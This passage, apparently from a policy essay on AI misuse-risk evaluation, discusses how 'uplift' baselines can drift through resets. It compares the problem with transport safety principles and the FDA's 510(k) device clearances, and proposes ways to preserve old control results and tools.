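A fixed baseline may eventually need an update because scientists publish better methods, defences improve, and evaluators replace tasks that have become too easy. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies can review their thresholds periodically to reflect changes in risk and in society's tolerance for it, but does not say who would have to approve a change.

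A regular reset can turn a fixed baseline back into a moving one. Suppose open models gain 24 points a year, new closed models lead them by 8, and a regulator resets the baseline to the best open model every January. A closed model launched in January shows an uplift of 8 points, while one launched in mid-September shows 25 and fails. A company whose model fails in November can wait until January, when the same model will pass.

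Resets therefore need conditions on what can justify them. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a model's required protection to fall if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but not because of other companies' language models. This rule would let human progress raise the baseline without letting AI releases do so. It becomes harder to apply as chatbots write more of the information in circulation.

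An outside body could also be required to approve each reset and publish its reasons. In a GovAI survey, experts generally agreed that multiple stakeholders should set thresholds, which would be hard to reconcile with letting a company change its baseline alone. Parts of this procedure already exist. OpenAI has to announce when it uses its clause on rivals' safeguards, and Anthropic's board and trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk. Nobody appears to have combined public reasons and outside approval into a rule for baselines.

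Companies should keep reporting the old baseline after a reset, much as statistical offices link an old price index to a new one. If the baseline moves from 30 to 54, a model that scores 62 is 8 points above the new baseline. Adding the 24 points between the baselines gives its full 32-point uplift over the old one, provided that the task and the scale have not changed.

| Remedy | Origin | What it requires | What it prevents | Main weakness |
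|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated baseline | Already in OpenAI's framework | A record of old tools and results | A limit that rises with each release | Harder to measure every year |
| Both comparisons | Logical option, close to Chen and Alaga's first recommendation | Separate groups for the old tools, the best open model and the new model | A small increase that hides a large total | Small differences need very large trials |
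| Cap on cumulative uplift | Logical option | Regular tests of all public models, including combinations | Risk creep across companies | No single company may be responsible for a breach |
| Limit on total risk | Practice in aviation and nuclear power | Estimates of attempts, success and harm | A verdict that depends on the baseline | Very uncertain estimates |
| Reviewed resets | Periodic review from the Frontier Model Forum; outside approval is a logical option | An independent body that can refuse | Quiet or self-serving changes | An approved reset can still loosen the limit |

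### Lessons from trains and medical devices

Some relative standards don't drift. GAMAB, the European transport principle of "globally at least as good", permits no increase in risk, so applying it repeatedly permits none either. A 25-point limit on uplift over the best open model is much looser because it allows each release to add some risk.

In the invented example, GAMAB would let a company release its new model only with safeguards that keep novices at or below 54, the score they can already reach. Measurement error could still cause drift. If evaluators missed a real increase of 2 points at each release, ten releases could add 20 points without anyone noticing.

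The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that developers could commit to safeguards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information to make this possible. The effect depends on which companies set that baseline. If three companies' safeguards stop 95%, 90% and 30% of harmful requests, a developer would have to stop 95% to match the best company but only 30% to match the worst. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

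Williams and colleagues give no accident data to show whether GAMAB has made transport safer, so the case for it rests more on its logic than on its record. The analogy to AI is also imperfect. A new train often replaces an old one, so passengers no longer face the old train's risk, but a new AI model adds to those already available, and an attacker can choose whichever has the weakest safeguards. Transport regulators can also learn from accident records, while mass-casualty attacks are too rare to provide much evidence.

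Medical device regulation in the US is a cautionary example of chained comparisons. Under the 510(k) procedure, which dates from 1976, a manufacturer can bring many kinds of device to market by showing that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device may use different technology if it is as safe and effective as the existing one and raises no different safety questions. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the new device, another manufacturer can use it as the comparison for its own.

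In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such chain from a metal-on-metal hip implant, the ASR XL, back through nearly a hundred devices over more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the implant without a clinical trial. Its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it in 2010 after registry data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

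In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) procedure generally did not establish whether a device was safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. However, the institute did not claim that the devices already on sale were generally unsafe. The evidence therefore shows that repeated comparisons can lead to a product very different from anything researchers have tested thoroughly, but not that the average device became more dangerous. In 2019 the FDA moved some way towards fixed standards by letting manufacturers of certain well-understood devices meet set performance criteria instead of comparing their product directly with an older one.

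Drift would probably be harder to correct in AI. A manufacturer can at least recall devices that hospitals have not yet implanted, but a developer can't recall open weights. The FDA reviews each 510(k) application, whereas AI companies mostly judge their own models. A device also has a stated intended use, while a general-purpose model can help with thousands of tasks, including some that nobody thought to test. AI evaluators do have the advantage of being able to keep an exact copy of an old open model and run it again years later.

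### Keeping an old baseline usable

Most of these remedies depend on a fixed baseline that evaluators can still measure. The best starting point is an archive of control results from trials in which participants had no AI. As well as average scores, researchers should keep the plans or protocols that participants produced, along with the instructions, time limits, recruitment criteria and scoring guide.

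Graders' standards can change, so new graders should score the old plans again, mixed with new ones and without dates. If they give the old no-AI plans an average of 36 instead of 30, a new model that scores 62 adds 26 points, not 32. Rescoring can't correct for differences between the old and new participants, who weren't randomly assigned between the two trials. A small new control group using the archived tools can help estimate those differences. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could supply part of such an archive, since its 76 control participants worked in 2025 on computers that blocked chatbots and AI summaries. But its results would represent search without AI in 2025, not the tools of 2021.

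Evaluators can also store the baseline tools. For a 2021 baseline, they would need copies of websites, journals, textbooks and software, plus a way to search them offline. They could not fully recreate a 2021 search engine, because its ranking system ran on the company's own computers. A large collection would also raise copyright problems, and one built around biological weapons would need protection from theft.

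Old AI models can be easier to preserve than the old web, which matters for fixed baselines that include AI, such as the 2023 example in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Anyone can keep an open model from that year, but evaluators depend on developers to keep retired closed models running. Even an unchanged model may produce better results today because people have become better at using it, so evaluators should also store the old instructions and software. They should keep the test tasks private, since a later model that had trained on them would appear to provide more uplift than it does.

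Where no control results exist, experts have to estimate the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to do this for a world without large language models. The researchers start from how often similar events have happened, add case studies and incident reports, and ask at least one specialist to review each scenario in full. To test the review process, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. Other evaluators could use the same check to see whether reviewers examine the figures or simply accept them.

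A baseline is easier to maintain if it has a separate estimate for each factor, as in the cyber models of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The researchers published a worked example for ransomware attacks on small businesses, with values for attackers with and without AI. If better evidence about past ransom payments emerges, evaluators can correct that estimate and leave the others alone.

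Experts' judgments can be badly wrong. GovAI reports that language models have already crossed capability thresholds that experts did not expect them to reach until after 2030. Estimates of past conditions may be more reliable than these forecasts about AI, but evaluators should still record a range and the reasons behind it. They should also collect the estimates soon, because an expert asked in 2035 what a novice could do in 2021 will struggle to ignore what became easier in between.
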